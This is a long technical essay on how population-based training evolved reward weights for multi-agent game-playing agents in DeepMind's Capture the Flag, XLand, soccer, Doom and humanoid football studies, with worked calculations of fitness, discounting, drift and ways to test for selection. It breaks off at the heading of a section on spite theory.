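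The Capture the Flag formula has the same effect. Because it adds the teammates' ratings together, a defeat counts equally against both. The system can distinguish teammates only by their results with other partners, so a player that contributes little ends up with a low rating after enough games.

This protection depends on using the team's result as fitness. If fitness were the number of flags each player captured, an agent could raise its fitness by taking captures from its teammate, even if the team won no more often. The protection also covers only the outer process. An agent's internal reward could still reinforce behavior that hurts its teammate, although the resulting defeats would make that reward less likely to spread.

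### How XLand compared agents across many games

DeepMind's XLand agents also trained in multiplayer games, but their fitness depended on their own rewards rather than on beating each other. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues describe them in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). XLand is a simulated 3D world that can generate a vast number of competitive, cooperative and mixed games for one to three players. Each player has a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A game lasts 900 time steps, and a player receives one point for each step in which its goal is met.

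Averaging the raw points would give too much weight to games with high possible scores. Suppose the best known players can meet the goal for 800 steps in an easy game but only 40 in a hard one. Agent A scores 800 and 10, and agent B scores 760 and 40. A has the higher average, 405 against 400, although it is only slightly better at the easy game and much worse at the hard one. Dividing each score by the best known result gives A 1.00 and 0.25, and B 0.95 and 1.00, which puts B clearly ahead.

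Stooke and colleagues normalised scores in this way. They took the best known result for a game to be the score that the best mixture of existing agents could secure against the least favourable co-players. This made the score partly relative, but every agent in the population faced the same standard at a given time. Agents could also exceed the standard, and the final agent's median score on the test tasks was 112% of it.

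Even normalised averages can hide failures. An agent that scores 1 on 85 tasks and 0 on the other 15 averages 0.85. The copying rule therefore used the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of each agent's scores. An agent scores at least its 10th percentile on about 90% of tasks, and in this example that percentile is 0. Leaving out percentiles above the median also kept an agent from doing well by excelling at fewer than half of the tasks.

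From the third of five training generations onward, one agent could replace another only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its score was at least as high at all three percentiles.
- The sum of its three scores was more than 1% higher.

For example, an agent with scores of 0.22, 0.42 and 0.80 could replace one with 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80. An agent with 0.25, 0.42 and 0.78 could not, because its median is lower, even though its total is higher. The system checked the population every 100 million steps and made the eligible copy with the largest ratio between the two sums. It did not overwrite an agent that had been replaced within the previous 250 million steps. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which the better agent must be ahead at every percentile, but the paper's rule allows ties.

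The rule was meant to produce agents with broad ability, but an agent can fail completely on fewer than a tenth of the tasks without changing any of the three numbers. The rule also compares sorted scores rather than individual tasks, so an agent can replace another that is better at a particular game. The first two generations used a simpler fitness measure, the share of tasks in which an agent earned any reward.

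The best agent's 10th-percentile score on the test tasks rose from 23% at the end of the second generation to 82% at the end of the fifth, while the median rose from 79% to 112%. The largest gains were on the tasks where agents had been weakest, which was the aim of the measure. But the learning objective also changed between these generations, so the gains can't all be attributed to the copying rule.

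*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space (2023)*, a later XLand paper, also normalises scores but usually reports only the 20th percentile. A single number always ranks two agents, whereas the three-percentile rule can leave both in place because each is better on at least one percentile.

XLand's evaluation also closed the second route in the ten-agent example, although that was not its stated purpose. Stooke and colleagues tested each agent with a fixed set of co-players: one that never moved, one that acted at random, and the best agents from earlier generations. Members of the current population did not play each other in these tests, so no agent could lower a rival's score. An agent could still gain by blocking a co-player, but only when this helped it meet its own goal. XLand did not test how this affects evolved rewards, because its PBT adjusted learning settings and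 the choice of training tasks, while the games supplied the rewards.

When agents share a game, a designer can use the same approach by training them together but calculating fitness from separate games with fixed co-players. These separate games take extra computing power, whereas Elo ratings come from training matches that the agents play anyway. XLand's validation set, for example, contained 2,900 combinations of world and game, to be played with several co-players. Agents may also learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed set of co-players, and co-players that are challenging early in training may later be too easy. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by adding the best agent of each generation to the set before the next generation began.

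## Designing a reward that can evolve: the Capture the Flag agents

Each Capture the Flag agent learned from its own table of rewards, which evolved along with the agent, whereas XLand's agents took their rewards from the games they played. Jaderberg and colleagues released the Capture the Flag study as a preprint in 2018 and published it in *Science* in May 2019. They had to decide which events could carry a reward, whether each event counted as good or bad, how large the rewards were at the start and how they could change.

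### The game

Capture the Flag is a mode of the 1999 video game Quake III Arena. Each of two teams has a base with a flag in it, and the team that captures more flags in five minutes wins. To capture a flag, a player picks it up by touching it and carries it back to its own team's flag, which must be in place for the capture to count. Players can tag opponents with a disc-shaped gadget. A tagged player drops any flag it was carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. A teammate can then pick up the dropped flag by touching it, but if a player from the team that owns the flag touches it first, the flag returns immediately to its base.

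Fifteen times a second, each agent saw a first-person image of 84 × 84 pixels and chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. The agents had no map and no way to send each other messages. The layout changed from game to game, between randomly generated indoor mazes and hilly outdoor landscapes, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

### Why winning was not enough to learn from

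The obvious reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, given at the end of the game. Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent on this reward by having it play against copies of itself, and it learned nothing. *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's account of the work (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), shows the agent's Elo rating staying near 500, the level of an agent that acts at random.

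A five-minute game contains 4,500 decisions, and a single number at the end gives little sign of which ones mattered. Discounting makes the problem worse. The learning algorithm reduced the value of a reward by 1% for every step the agent had to wait for it:

| Time until the reward | Steps | Present value of a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 0.86 |
| 10 seconds | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1 minute | 900 | 0.0001 |
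| 5 minutes | 4,500 | 0.00000000000000000002 |

The result of the game therefore affected learning only in the last few seconds, when most games are already decided. Early in training, the agents probably learned little even from those seconds, because untrained teams rarely capture a flag and most of their games would have ended 0–0, with a reward of zero. A discount factor closer to 1 would have let the result affect earlier actions, but each action would then have received credit or blame for everything all four players did afterwards.

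Selection can still use a signal that is too sparse for learning. The exploit step depends only on which agents tend to win, not on which action won a game, and much of the luck averages out over 1,000 or more games. *PolicyEvolve (2025)* also selects on match results. It has language models write game-playing policies as programs and uses Elo ratings to pick which programs to develop further.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents on frequent rewards for events such as picking up a flag. They adjusted the size of those rewards by selecting for agents that won.

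### The inner and outer objectives

In the inner process, agent p looks for the policy π_p that maximises

J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E[ Σ γᵗ w_p(ρ_p,t) ], summed over the steps t = 0 to T of a game.

Here ρ_p,t is the agent's game-point signal at step t. It takes a different value for each of 13 game events, and the agent's reward table w_p converts each event into a number, the internal reward. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and T is the end of the game. E is the average over maps, other players and the randomness in everyone's actions.

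The outer process looks for reward tables and settings that maximise

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | **π**) = E[ P(agent p's team wins) ].

In this formula, φ_p stands for the agent's ordinary settings, such as its learning rate, and **π** for the policies of the whole population. The agent plays with the policy it learned from w_p under φ_p. A draw counts as a coin toss.

The reward table appears directly in the inner objective but affects the outer one only through the policy it produces. A table that greatly exaggerates the value of tagging is good by the outer measure if agents that learn from it win. The outer objective also depends on **π**, whereas Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward as the best one for a fixed range of environments. In Capture the Flag, the other players are part of the environment and their rewards are evolving too, so a table that wins against the current population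 may lose against a later one.

Intermediate rewards also change how far ahead an agent can effectively look. Suppose an agent will pick up the flag in ten seconds and capture it in twenty. If a pickup is worth 1 point and a capture 6, the discounted total is 0.22 + 0.29 = 0.51. The pickup contributes more than two fifths of this total, although it is worth only a sixth as many points as the capture.

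### Thirteen events and their signs

The table lists each event, the sign the designers gave it and the points it earns under Quake's default scoring. Jaderberg and colleagues used these points as the fixed reward for some of their comparison agents.

| Event | Fixed sign | Default points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its team's flag | + | 1 |
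| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| A teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
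| An opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | − | 0 |

The default scoring has no penalties, so an agent that learns from it loses nothing when the opponents capture a flag, even though their captures affect the result as much as its own team's do. Leaving aside tags and discounting, an agent earns 7 points if it picks up and captures one flag in a 1–0 win, and 21 if it picks up and captures three in a 3–4 loss.

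Under the default points, an agent also earns more by defending late than by defending early. If it tags an opponent who is heading for the flag, it earns 1 point. If it waits until the opponent has taken the flag, then tags the carrier and returns the flag, it earns 3. With a weight of 1 or −1 on every event, the agent would earn 1 point either way, because it would lose a point when the opponent picked up the flag. A larger penalty for the pickup would make the early tag the better choice.

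Whether teammates compete with each other also depends on the weights. Under the default points, a teammate's capture is worth nearly as much as the agent's own, so the agent has little reason to compete for the flag. The fixed signs guarantee only that a teammate's capture earns a positive reward. If the weights were 10 for the agent's own captures and 0.1 for its teammate's, the agent would gain by racing its teammate to the flag. Only the outer process, which selects on the team's result, would discourage this.

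### Where the weights start and how far they move

The starting weight for event i was

w⁽ⁱ⁾ = ε · s⁽ⁱ⁾,

where s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the fixed sign, +1 or −1, and ε is a random number from a log-uniform distribution between 0.1 and 10. In such a distribution, a value between 0.1 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 10. An ordinary uniform draw over the same range would put 91% of the weights above 1, and the population would start with hardly any small ones.

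The preprint does not make clear whether ε was drawn separately for each event or once per agent for all 13. With separate draws, the starting tables would differ widely, and in a quarter of all pairs of events, one weight would be more than ten times the other. With a single draw, every agent would initially value a pickup exactly as much as a capture, and only the overall scale of the rewards would differ between agents.

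Doubling all 13 weights doubles the reward for every course of action, so the best policy stays the same. However, it also makes the rewards count for more relative to the other terms in the learning objective, such as the bonus for varied actions. PBT adjusted the weight of that bonus too, so the population could reach much the same balance with different combinations of weights.

The occasional 20% changes after a copy are small compared with the range of the starting draws. Raising a weight from 0.1 to 10 would take 26 upward changes in a row, and a lineage could expect only about 22 changes, up or down, in the whole run. If each event had its own draw, the early part of the run was therefore mostly a choice among 30 random tables, and the later changes refined the ones that survived. If each agent had only one draw, every difference between an agent's weights had to come from the 20%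 changes, and it takes about four of those to double one weight relative to the others.

### Evolution could set the size of a reward but not its sign

The 20% changes could shrink a weight but never change its sign. Even 22 cuts in a row would leave it at 0.7% of its starting value. So Jaderberg and colleagues decided which events were good and which were bad, and evolution adjusted only how much each one counted.

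Fixing the signs makes the search far easier. Thirteen events allow 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations of signs. If the 30 agents had started with random signs, there would have been about a 0.4% chance that at least one had all 13 signs the designers wanted. Some wrong signs would also have done serious harm, because an agent penalized for capturing flags learns to stay away from them, whatever its other weights are.

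The drawback is that evolution cannot correct a designer's mistake about whether an event should be rewarded or penalized. For example, being tagged by an opponent sends the agent back to its own base. This usually wastes time, but it might occasionally help if the opponents are about to attack that base. If such cases were common, evolution could make the penalty for being tagged very small, but it could not turn it into a reward.

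The signs were easy to choose in Capture the Flag because only one team can win, so whatever sets the opponents back helps the agent's own side. From the first game, five of the 13 events rewarded an agent for tagging opponents or penalised it for their successes. If an evolved table has a large weight on tagging, selection determined the size of that weight, but the designers had already decided that harming opponents was good. In a mixed-motive game, a designer may want evolution to determine whether another player's success should count as good or bad, which is impossible if the signs are fixed.

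Giving each event two weights, one that rewards it and one that penalises it, allows the sign of its total reward to change during a run. If the weights are 1.0 and −0.9, the event is worth 0.1 overall. If the first weight then falls by 20% to 0.8, the total becomes −0.1, although neither weight has changed sign. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies (2025)* describes a population of agents built from similar pairs, with nine preferences that each have one reward term to encourage a behaviour and another to discourage it. Adding a small random amount to a weight, instead of multiplying it, would also allow the sign to change.

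### How well the agents played

Each of the 30 agents played about 450,000 games, or two billion steps, equivalent to more than four years of continuous play. With four agents in every game, the population played about 3.4 million games, which 1,920 processes ran in parallel.

The full agent, called For The Win (FTW), also had a new kind of memory. One part of its network updated at every step and another updated only every 5 to 19 steps, which helped it carry information over longer periods. It could also store and look up past experience in a separate memory module.

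The FTW agents' Elo ratings passed those of average human players after about 100,000 games and those of strong players after about 180,000. They ended near 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong players and 1,050 for average ones (Synced, 2019). Under the team Elo formula, two FTW agents should beat two strong human players about 97% of the time.

The human ratings came from 40 people with experience of first-person games, who played in five tournaments of eight people each. After two practice games against bots, each person played seven games with and against other people and two kinds of agents. Participants could not talk to each other and did not know which agents they were facing. The researchers counted the top 20%, only eight people, as strong.

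Teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two FTW agents. People beat a pair of FTW agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. Slashdot, quoting The Verge, gives win probabilities of 74% for all-agent teams, 52% for strong human players and 43% for average ones. The gap is smaller here, probably because each group had a mix of teammates and opponents. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

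Part of the agents' advantage came from more accurate tagging and faster reactions. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, although people were better at long range. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. When the researchers cancelled enough of the agents' successful tags to lower their accuracy to 40%, the agents still won about 90% of their games against a mid-level bot team, down from nearly all of them. For the 2019 version of the study, the researchers also trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%.

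Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of the original FTW agents. After six hours on one complex map that the agents had never trained on, the testers were winning consistently. They had played exploratory games to learn the agents' preferred routes and drawn maps of them. They talked to each other during play so that they could capture flags while avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, they found no strategy that worked reliably. They won 25% of these games and drew 6.3%, so the agents won about 69%.

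The agents' fitness depended on beating each other on maps that kept changing, which helps explain this weakness. None of them ever faced an opponent that had spent hours studying its habits on a single map, so selection did little to favour agents that varied their routes.

### What the evolved reward added

DeepMind's chart compares the full agent, rated near 1,600, with an agent that learned from the default points by playing against itself and stayed below 1,300, the level of strong human players. The gap of more than 300 points combines the effects of the population, the evolved reward and the new memory, so it does not isolate the effect of evolving the reward.

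Jaderberg and colleagues also trained versions that separate these ingredients and tested them in fetch, a version of Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent worked together on indoor maps they had not seen, and their score was the average number of flags they captured per match. None of the agents in this table had trained on fetch.

| Agent | Trained with | Reward | Memory | Flags |
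|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Default points | Ordinary | 9 |
| PBT with default points | Population of 30 | Default points | Ordinary | 14 |
| PBT with evolved rewards | Population of 30 | Evolved | Ordinary | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | Population of 30 | Evolved | Two-speed | 37 |

The two middle rows differ only in the reward. Evolving the reward raised the score from 14 flags to 23 (64%). Training in a population had added 5 flags and the new memory added another 14, so the evolved reward accounts for about a third of the total gain. For comparison, the game's built-in bots captured 14 flags.

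Fetch tests only a small part of a reward table. Without opponents, there are no tags or dropped flags, so only four of the 13 events can happen: a pickup or a capture by the agent or by its teammate. The scores show that agents with evolved rewards had become better at finding their way and sharing the work, but not whether penalties for the opponents' successes, which are absent from the default points, made them better at defending.

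Agents also didn't need an evolved reward to score well in fetch. Those that trained only on fetch, with a fixed, hand-written reward of 1 for each pickup or capture, reached 30 flags with ordinary memory and 44 with two-speed memory, though they had the advantage of practising the task they were tested on.

The default points are also a weak baseline. The preprint calls them hand-tuned, but they are the scores that Quake awards to human players, and nobody designed them to train a neural network. The agents with evolved rewards differed from the default agents in three ways. They received rewards or penalties for seven events that the default points ignore, they learned from a variety of reward tables within one population, and selection then changed those tables. Any of these differences could have produced some of the nine extra flags.

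The averages come from 10,000 matches, so they should be accurate for these particular agents. They do not measure how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the training, which matters more when a whole population produces only one result.

Memory also mattered in later work. *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues, 2020) reported significant improvements in Capture the Flag from a different two-speed agent design. In a DeepMind Lab task where an agent has to remember an object and later choose a different one, the new agents averaged 65, compared with 35 for agents with ordinary memory.

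Additional training runs could separate evolution's contribution from the designers'. One population could learn from all 13 events with each weight fixed at 1 or −1, which would show how much the longer list of events and the correct signs achieve by themselves. A second could keep its random starting weights while PBT adjusted everything else, which would test the benefit of varied weights. A third could use the final evolved weights from the first game. In the 2017 experiments, PBT did better than training with its final settings from the start. If the same held for rewards, part of the benefit would come from changing them during training.

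## Reading what the rewards became

The fetch scores suggest that evolved rewards helped the Capture the Flag agents, but they don't show what those rewards were or why they changed. A reward weight may double during a run because the higher value helped agents win, because it drifted at random, or because it spread from an agent that was good for other reasons.

### Three of the thirteen Capture the Flag weights

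Jaderberg and colleagues show how three of the 13 reward weights changed over the 450,000 games. The agent's weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents' captures both doubled. None of the preprint's figures shows the other ten weights. A chart of population averages covers only ordinary settings, such as the learning rate.

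The most useful missing weight is the one on the agent's own captures. If it also doubled, the agents' rewards shifted from an intermediate step, picking up the flag, to the events that decide a match. If it stayed the same, they shifted towards stopping the opponents. The caption also doesn't specify which tagging event it means, tagging an opponent with the flag or one without it.

The chart plots "relative" magnitudes without defining the comparison. If each value is a share of the total, a fall in one weight raises the plotted values of all the others. Suppose the pickup weight is 6 and the other twelve add up to 4. If the pickup weight falls to 1 and nothing else changes, each other weight's share doubles because the total drops from 10 to 5.

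Even a true doubling has a limited effect on what an agent learns. With a discount of 1% per step, an event's present value halves for every 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds, further away it is. Doubling the penalty for a capture therefore makes a capture 14.6 seconds away matter as much as one 10 seconds away did before.

The agents' behaviour changed too. Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second clips and used an algorithm to sort them into 32 types of behaviour. Waiting in the opponents' base appeared early. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more frequent towards the end, which fits the larger penalty for the opponents' captures. However, none of the three published weights explains why agents started following teammates and then stopped, so behaviour can change for other reasons.

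### Soccer: a penalty that faded and returned

The soccer agents' rewards are easier to follow over time because there were only four. In the 2019 study, Liu and colleagues used evolution to set the weights of a reward for the team's goals, a penalty for goals conceded, a reward for the agent moving towards the ball and a reward for the ball moving towards the opponents' goal.

The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in the run and rose again near the end. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agents learning to score before they learned to defend. The reward for moving towards the ball soon lost importance. Over the same period, the agents chased the ball less directly, teammates spread out and passes of more than 10 metres became much more common. In a test where passing was the sensible choice, an agent at 5 billion steps completed 0 passes in 100 attempts with its teammate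 on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. At 80 billion steps, the figures were 76 and 56.

The early fall in the penalty looks odd, because fitness counted conceding as heavily as scoring. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. If p is the chance that the agent's team scores first and q the chance that the opponents do, the expected match result, with a draw worth half a win, is

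p + ½(1 − p − q) = ½ + ½(p − q).

With weight s on scoring and c on conceding, and leaving aside discounting and the other two rewards, the agent learned from

s·p − c·q.

The two objectives agree exactly when c equals s. When c is zero, the agent gains nothing by turning a defeat into a draw.

However, a zero penalty does little damage when draws are rare. If nearly every match ends in a goal, q is about 1 − p, and the agent's reward becomes (s + c)·p − c. The penalty has the same effect as a larger reward for scoring, and an agent without it still has a reason to defend, because a conceded goal ends its chance to score. The penalty has a separate effect once many matches end without a goal. Better defence may have made draws common, which could explain why the penalty came back, but Liu and colleagues do not report how the share of draws changed.

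A reward with a small weight can still have a large influence. Even in trained agents, the two movement rewards made up most of the expected reward at the start of a match, and the goal rewards became the larger share only when one team gained an advantage. Goals are rare, but an agent can earn a movement reward at every step.

One version of the soccer agents also evolved a separate discount factor for each reward. Over the run, the agents came to look further ahead for goals and for moving the ball towards the goal, but less far ahead for running at the ball. A reward of w at every step has a total present value of w/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For a weight of 1, that is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 20 when γ is 0.95, so a reward whose discount factor fell from 0.99 to 0.95 would lose four fifths of its influence without any change on a chart of the weights.

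### Doom: evolved weights with no published history

Petrenko and colleagues evolved reward weights in their Doom duels but do not report how the weights changed. The agents received rewards for killing the opponent, dealing damage and picking up new weapons, and penalties for dying, losing armour and switching weapons too often. PBT adjusted the reward weights along with the learning rate, the bonus for varied actions and one setting of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the network.

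Fitness was 1 for outscoring the opponent and 0 for anything else, so a tie was as bad as a defeat. This favours risk. An agent that wins 50% of its duels and loses the rest has a fitness of 0.5, while one that wins 40% and ties the rest has a fitness of 0.4. If a tie counted as half a win, as in Capture the Flag, the second agent would have the higher fitness, 0.7 to 0.5. Scoring ties as defeats might well have reduced the evolved penalty for dying, and a record of the reward weights would have shown whether it did.

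The best agent from this population played 100 matches against the best agent from a population that had trained only against the game's built-in bots. It won 78, lost 3 and tied 19. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the bot-trained agent had adapted too closely to one type of opponent. The result provides little evidence about evolved rewards, since both populations evolved theirs. The populations differed in their opponents and in their fitness measure, which was the number of kills for the one trained against bots.

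It is unclear whether good reward weights could spread in this run. The paper's main text describes copying both the network and the settings, but the appendix mentions only the network. If the appendix is complete, an overwritten agent received a better network but kept its own reward weights. Selection could then affect the weights only indirectly, by leaving those of the top 30% unchanged while the system kept altering the others.

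### Humanoid football: more rewards than the population could tune

A later study, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), replaced the simple soccer bodies with simulated humans that had 56 controllable joint movements. The players first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two against two in populations of 16. Both players on a team were copies of the same agent, so they always had the same reward weights.

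The four football rewards were almost the same as in the earlier study. PBT adjusted a weight and a discount factor for each reward. It also adjusted four numbers that set how much each drill influenced play, and one that set the overall strength of that influence. That makes 13 settings, not counting those of the learning algorithm.

Liu and colleagues then added two rewards meant to encourage teamwork, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for spreading out to control more of the pitch. Each had its own weight and discount factor, which raised the number of settings to 17. The players did worse overall. They ran, got up after falls and controlled the ball about as well as before, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower.

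PBT could have come close to the original rewards by making the two new weights very small, but it did not recover the original performance during 80 billion steps of training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rewards encouraged conflicting behavior, and that a population of 16 may be too small to tune so many settings. Without a record of the weights, it is hard to tell whether the new ones stayed large or shrank only after they had harmed training. Each version of the training had three separate populations, so the result does not depend on a single unlucky run.

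Removing rewards also caused problems. Players trained only on goals scored and conceded could score, but they moved slowly and never learned to get up after a fall.

The reward for running at the ball still made up most of a trained humanoid's expected reward, whereas its weight had shrunk in the earlier soccer run. In the earlier study, any player could earn this reward by chasing the ball, even if a teammate was doing the same. The humanoid version gave it only to the teammate nearest the ball. This removed the incentive to crowd the ball, which reduced the selection pressure to shrink the weight. The humanoids learned to share the work, and by the end of training, when one was close to the ball, its teammate stayed away more than 85% of the time.

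### Two ways selection could explain the Capture the Flag weights

The first explanation is that hindering the opponents helps a team win. Tagging a flag carrier stops an attack, and a penalty for the opponents' captures gives an agent a reason to defend. The late return of home-base defence fits this explanation.

The designers had fixed the signs, so this would not mean that selection favoured harm for its own sake. If the account is right, the penalties for the opponents' other successes, such as picking up the flag, should also have grown. Those weights are among the ten that the preprint leaves out.

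The other explanation is that the rewards worked as a curriculum, teaching easy skills first. Jaderberg and colleagues tested what information they could read from the agent's network at different stages of training. The agent learned about its own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate. A large reward for pickups is useful while an agent is still learning to reach the flag. Later it can become a distraction, because repeatedly picking up the flag and losing it may earn more than guarding the base. The fading reward for running at the ball in soccer follows the same pattern.

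The curriculum account also explains why the penalty for the opponents' captures might grow late in training. Untrained teams hardly ever capture a flag, so at first this penalty almost never applies. At that stage, two agents with very different penalties would learn the same things, and selection could not favour either. The size of the penalty starts to matter only when opponents become good enough to score.

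The two explanations are compatible. The curriculum best explains the fall in the pickup weight, and the value of stopping opponents best explains the other two changes. But both hold only if selection changed the weights.

### How far a weight moves by chance

The rules of the Capture the Flag run make it possible to calculate how far a weight would drift if it had no effect on winning. Changes that multiply are easiest to add up as logarithms. Multiplying by 1.2 adds 0.182 and multiplying by 0.8 subtracts 0.223, a typical size of 0.204. With a 5% chance of a change at each explore step, the standard deviation of the logarithm after n steps is about

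0.204 × √(0.05n).

For a lineage with the maximum of about 450 explore steps, this gives 0.97, or a factor of 2.6 when converted back from logarithms. With only 45 steps, the factor is 1.4. The true number of steps depends on the copying rule, which is unclear. If the weaker agent in every pair copied, about half the population would copy in each round, and a lineage would pass through about 225 explore steps.

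| Explore steps in the lineage | Expected changes per weight | One standard deviation | Chance that a given weight at least doubles | Chance that at least one of 13 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 22.5 | factor of 2.6 | 11% | 79% |
| 225 | 11.3 | factor of 2.0 | 8% | 68% |
| 45 | 2.3 | factor of 1.4 | 1% | 12% |

Because the changes are biased downward, the chance of doubling stays fairly low even with 450 steps, and a fall needs less explanation than a rise.

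Comparing one weight with another removes this bias, but it also combines the random movement of both. After 450 steps, one standard deviation in the ratio of two weights is a factor of 3.9, and a given ratio at least doubles 31% of the time. Comparing ratios may be fairer, since the published chart shows relative magnitudes.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how Jaderberg and colleagues chose which three weights to show, which they do not explain in the preprint. With 450 steps and no selection, two or more of the 13 weights would at least double in about 45% of runs, so two doublings are unremarkable if they picked the three weights that had moved the most. If they had named the tagging reward and the capture penalty before the run, the doublings would be good evidence of selection, because both would double by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

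The same calculation gives different results for the other runs. In Doom, a weight had up to 500 chances to change, each with a 15% probability, so up to 75 changes would be expected. One standard deviation is then a factor of nearly 5, so large movements would mean little by themselves. In soccer, a run of 50 billion frames allowed about 12 changes per weight. If each was 20% up or down, one standard deviation is a factor of 2. Random changes alone would rarely bring the conceding penalty close to zero, since even ten cuts of 20% in a row leave 11% of the starting value. It is more likely that agents that started with a low penalty spread through the population.

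### Weights that spread with a good network

The drift calculation follows one lineage. A population's average can move much further, because agents start with different weights and some lineages replace others.

Suppose one of 30 agents finds a good way to carry the flag home, thanks to a lucky learning rate. Its tagging weight happens to be 2, while the average is 1. The other agents copy its tagging weight along with its network. Once its descendants fill the population, the average tagging weight has doubled, even if that weight never helped anyone win. Biologists call this hitchhiking, because a gene can become common by sitting next to a useful one on the same chromosome.

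In Capture the Flag, each copy took the whole reward table along with the network, so hitchhiking could be very strong. If every starting weight was a separate random draw between 0.1 and 10, two agents' weights for the same event would differ by a factor of at least two in 72% of cases. A change of dominant lineage could therefore easily double or halve a weight. It would also change all 13 weights at once, possibly for a reason unrelated to any of them.

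The crossover in the 2019 soccer run weakened this effect. Suppose one network repeatedly doubles its numbers until it fills all 32 places. After each doubling, half of the copies are new, and only half of the new copies inherit a given weight from their parent. So the share of copies with the founder's weight falls by a quarter with each doubling. After five doublings, it is 0.75⁵, or 24%, which is about eight agents. Under the Capture the Flag rule, all 32 would have the founder's weight, apart from later random changes.

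### Checks for selection

The simplest check is to repeat the run. Liu and colleagues trained one version of their soccer agents three times with different random starting points. The learning rate of the network that estimates future reward changed in much the same way each time, as did the strength of the bonus for varied actions. They reasoned that a setting with no effect on performance should change less consistently, because its changes would be a side effect of selection on other settings. They do not mention the reward weights among the consistent settings.

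With only three runs, a weight that is equally likely to rise or fall will move in the same direction in all of them a quarter of the time. With six runs, this would happen about 3% of the time. Consistent falls are weaker evidence when the random changes have a downward bias. Under the 450-step calculation, an unselected weight ends below its starting value in about two thirds of runs, so it would fall in all three runs about 30% of the time. Doom's rule for random changes has no such bias.

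Dummy weights provide a check that needs less computation. A dummy weight is a number in the reward table that is copied and randomly changed like the others, but belongs to an event that never happens. Any movement in it comes from drift, hitchhiking or bias in the random changes. Without selection, a real weight has a 1 in 20 chance of rising more than all of 19 dummies. Keeping the overall chance of a false positive at 1 in 20 when testing all 13 weights takes about 260 dummies, which add almost no computation because they are only numbers.

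Researchers can add dummy weights even after a run has finished, because these weights have no effect on play and so could not have changed which agents copied which. With a complete log of the copies, a researcher can give each starting agent some dummy weights and pass them down the recorded family tree, changing them randomly at each explore step. The log should also include every agent's full reward table and how often each event occurred, since a weight's influence depends on both.

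A weight that moves more than the dummies probably affected selection, but this does not show how. The most direct test of a reward is to give it to learners with untrained networks and compare them with learners that use the starting reward weights. This separates the reward's effect from the skill of the network it evolved with. Zheng, Oh and Hessel (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, built a similar separation into their method, which learns a reward function over many lifetimes of experience. In small experiments, their learned rewards captured knowledge about when to explore and when to use what an agent already knows.

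Fresh learners can fail even if the rewards were useful in the original run. If the rewards worked as a curriculum, the final weights suit experts and may be bad for beginners. One remedy is to replay the full sequence of weights, so that each learner gets them at the stage of training when they were originally used. Another is to copy a half-trained agent several times and train some copies with the old weights and others with the new ones, against the same opponents. The copies start with the same skill, so any consistent difference that develops comes from the weights.

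For Capture the Flag, the explanations predict different results:

| Check | Stopping opponents helps win | Rewards work as a curriculum | Drift or hitchhiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Tagging reward and capture penalty usually rise | Pickup reward usually falls once agents can reach the flag | No consistent direction, apart from any bias in the changes |
| Dummy weights | These two weights rise more than the dummies | Pickup weight falls more than the dummies | Real weights move about as much as the dummies |
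| Half-trained copies, old weights against new | New weights win more, mainly through better defence | New weights win more, but only after the early stage | No consistent difference |

The half-trained copies are probably the best first test for anyone with limited computing power. They need only a few partial runs, and they measure how changing the weights affects an agent's results. Repeated full runs take far more computing power, as each humanoid football population took about six weeks to train.

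## When selection on standing favours harming others: the theory

A reward for harming rivals can spread even when acting on it lowers an agent's own payoff, as long as the rivals lose enough. Biologists call such behaviour spite, and William Hamilton argued in 1970 that natural selection could favour it. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) connects Hamilton's idea to relative payoff, because the individual gives up some of its own payoff but a competitor loses more. A commercial example is predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss to hurt a rival. Later theory can be used to calculate how much harm makes up for a given loss, which depends mostly on the size of the population.

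### Schaffer's condition for finite populations

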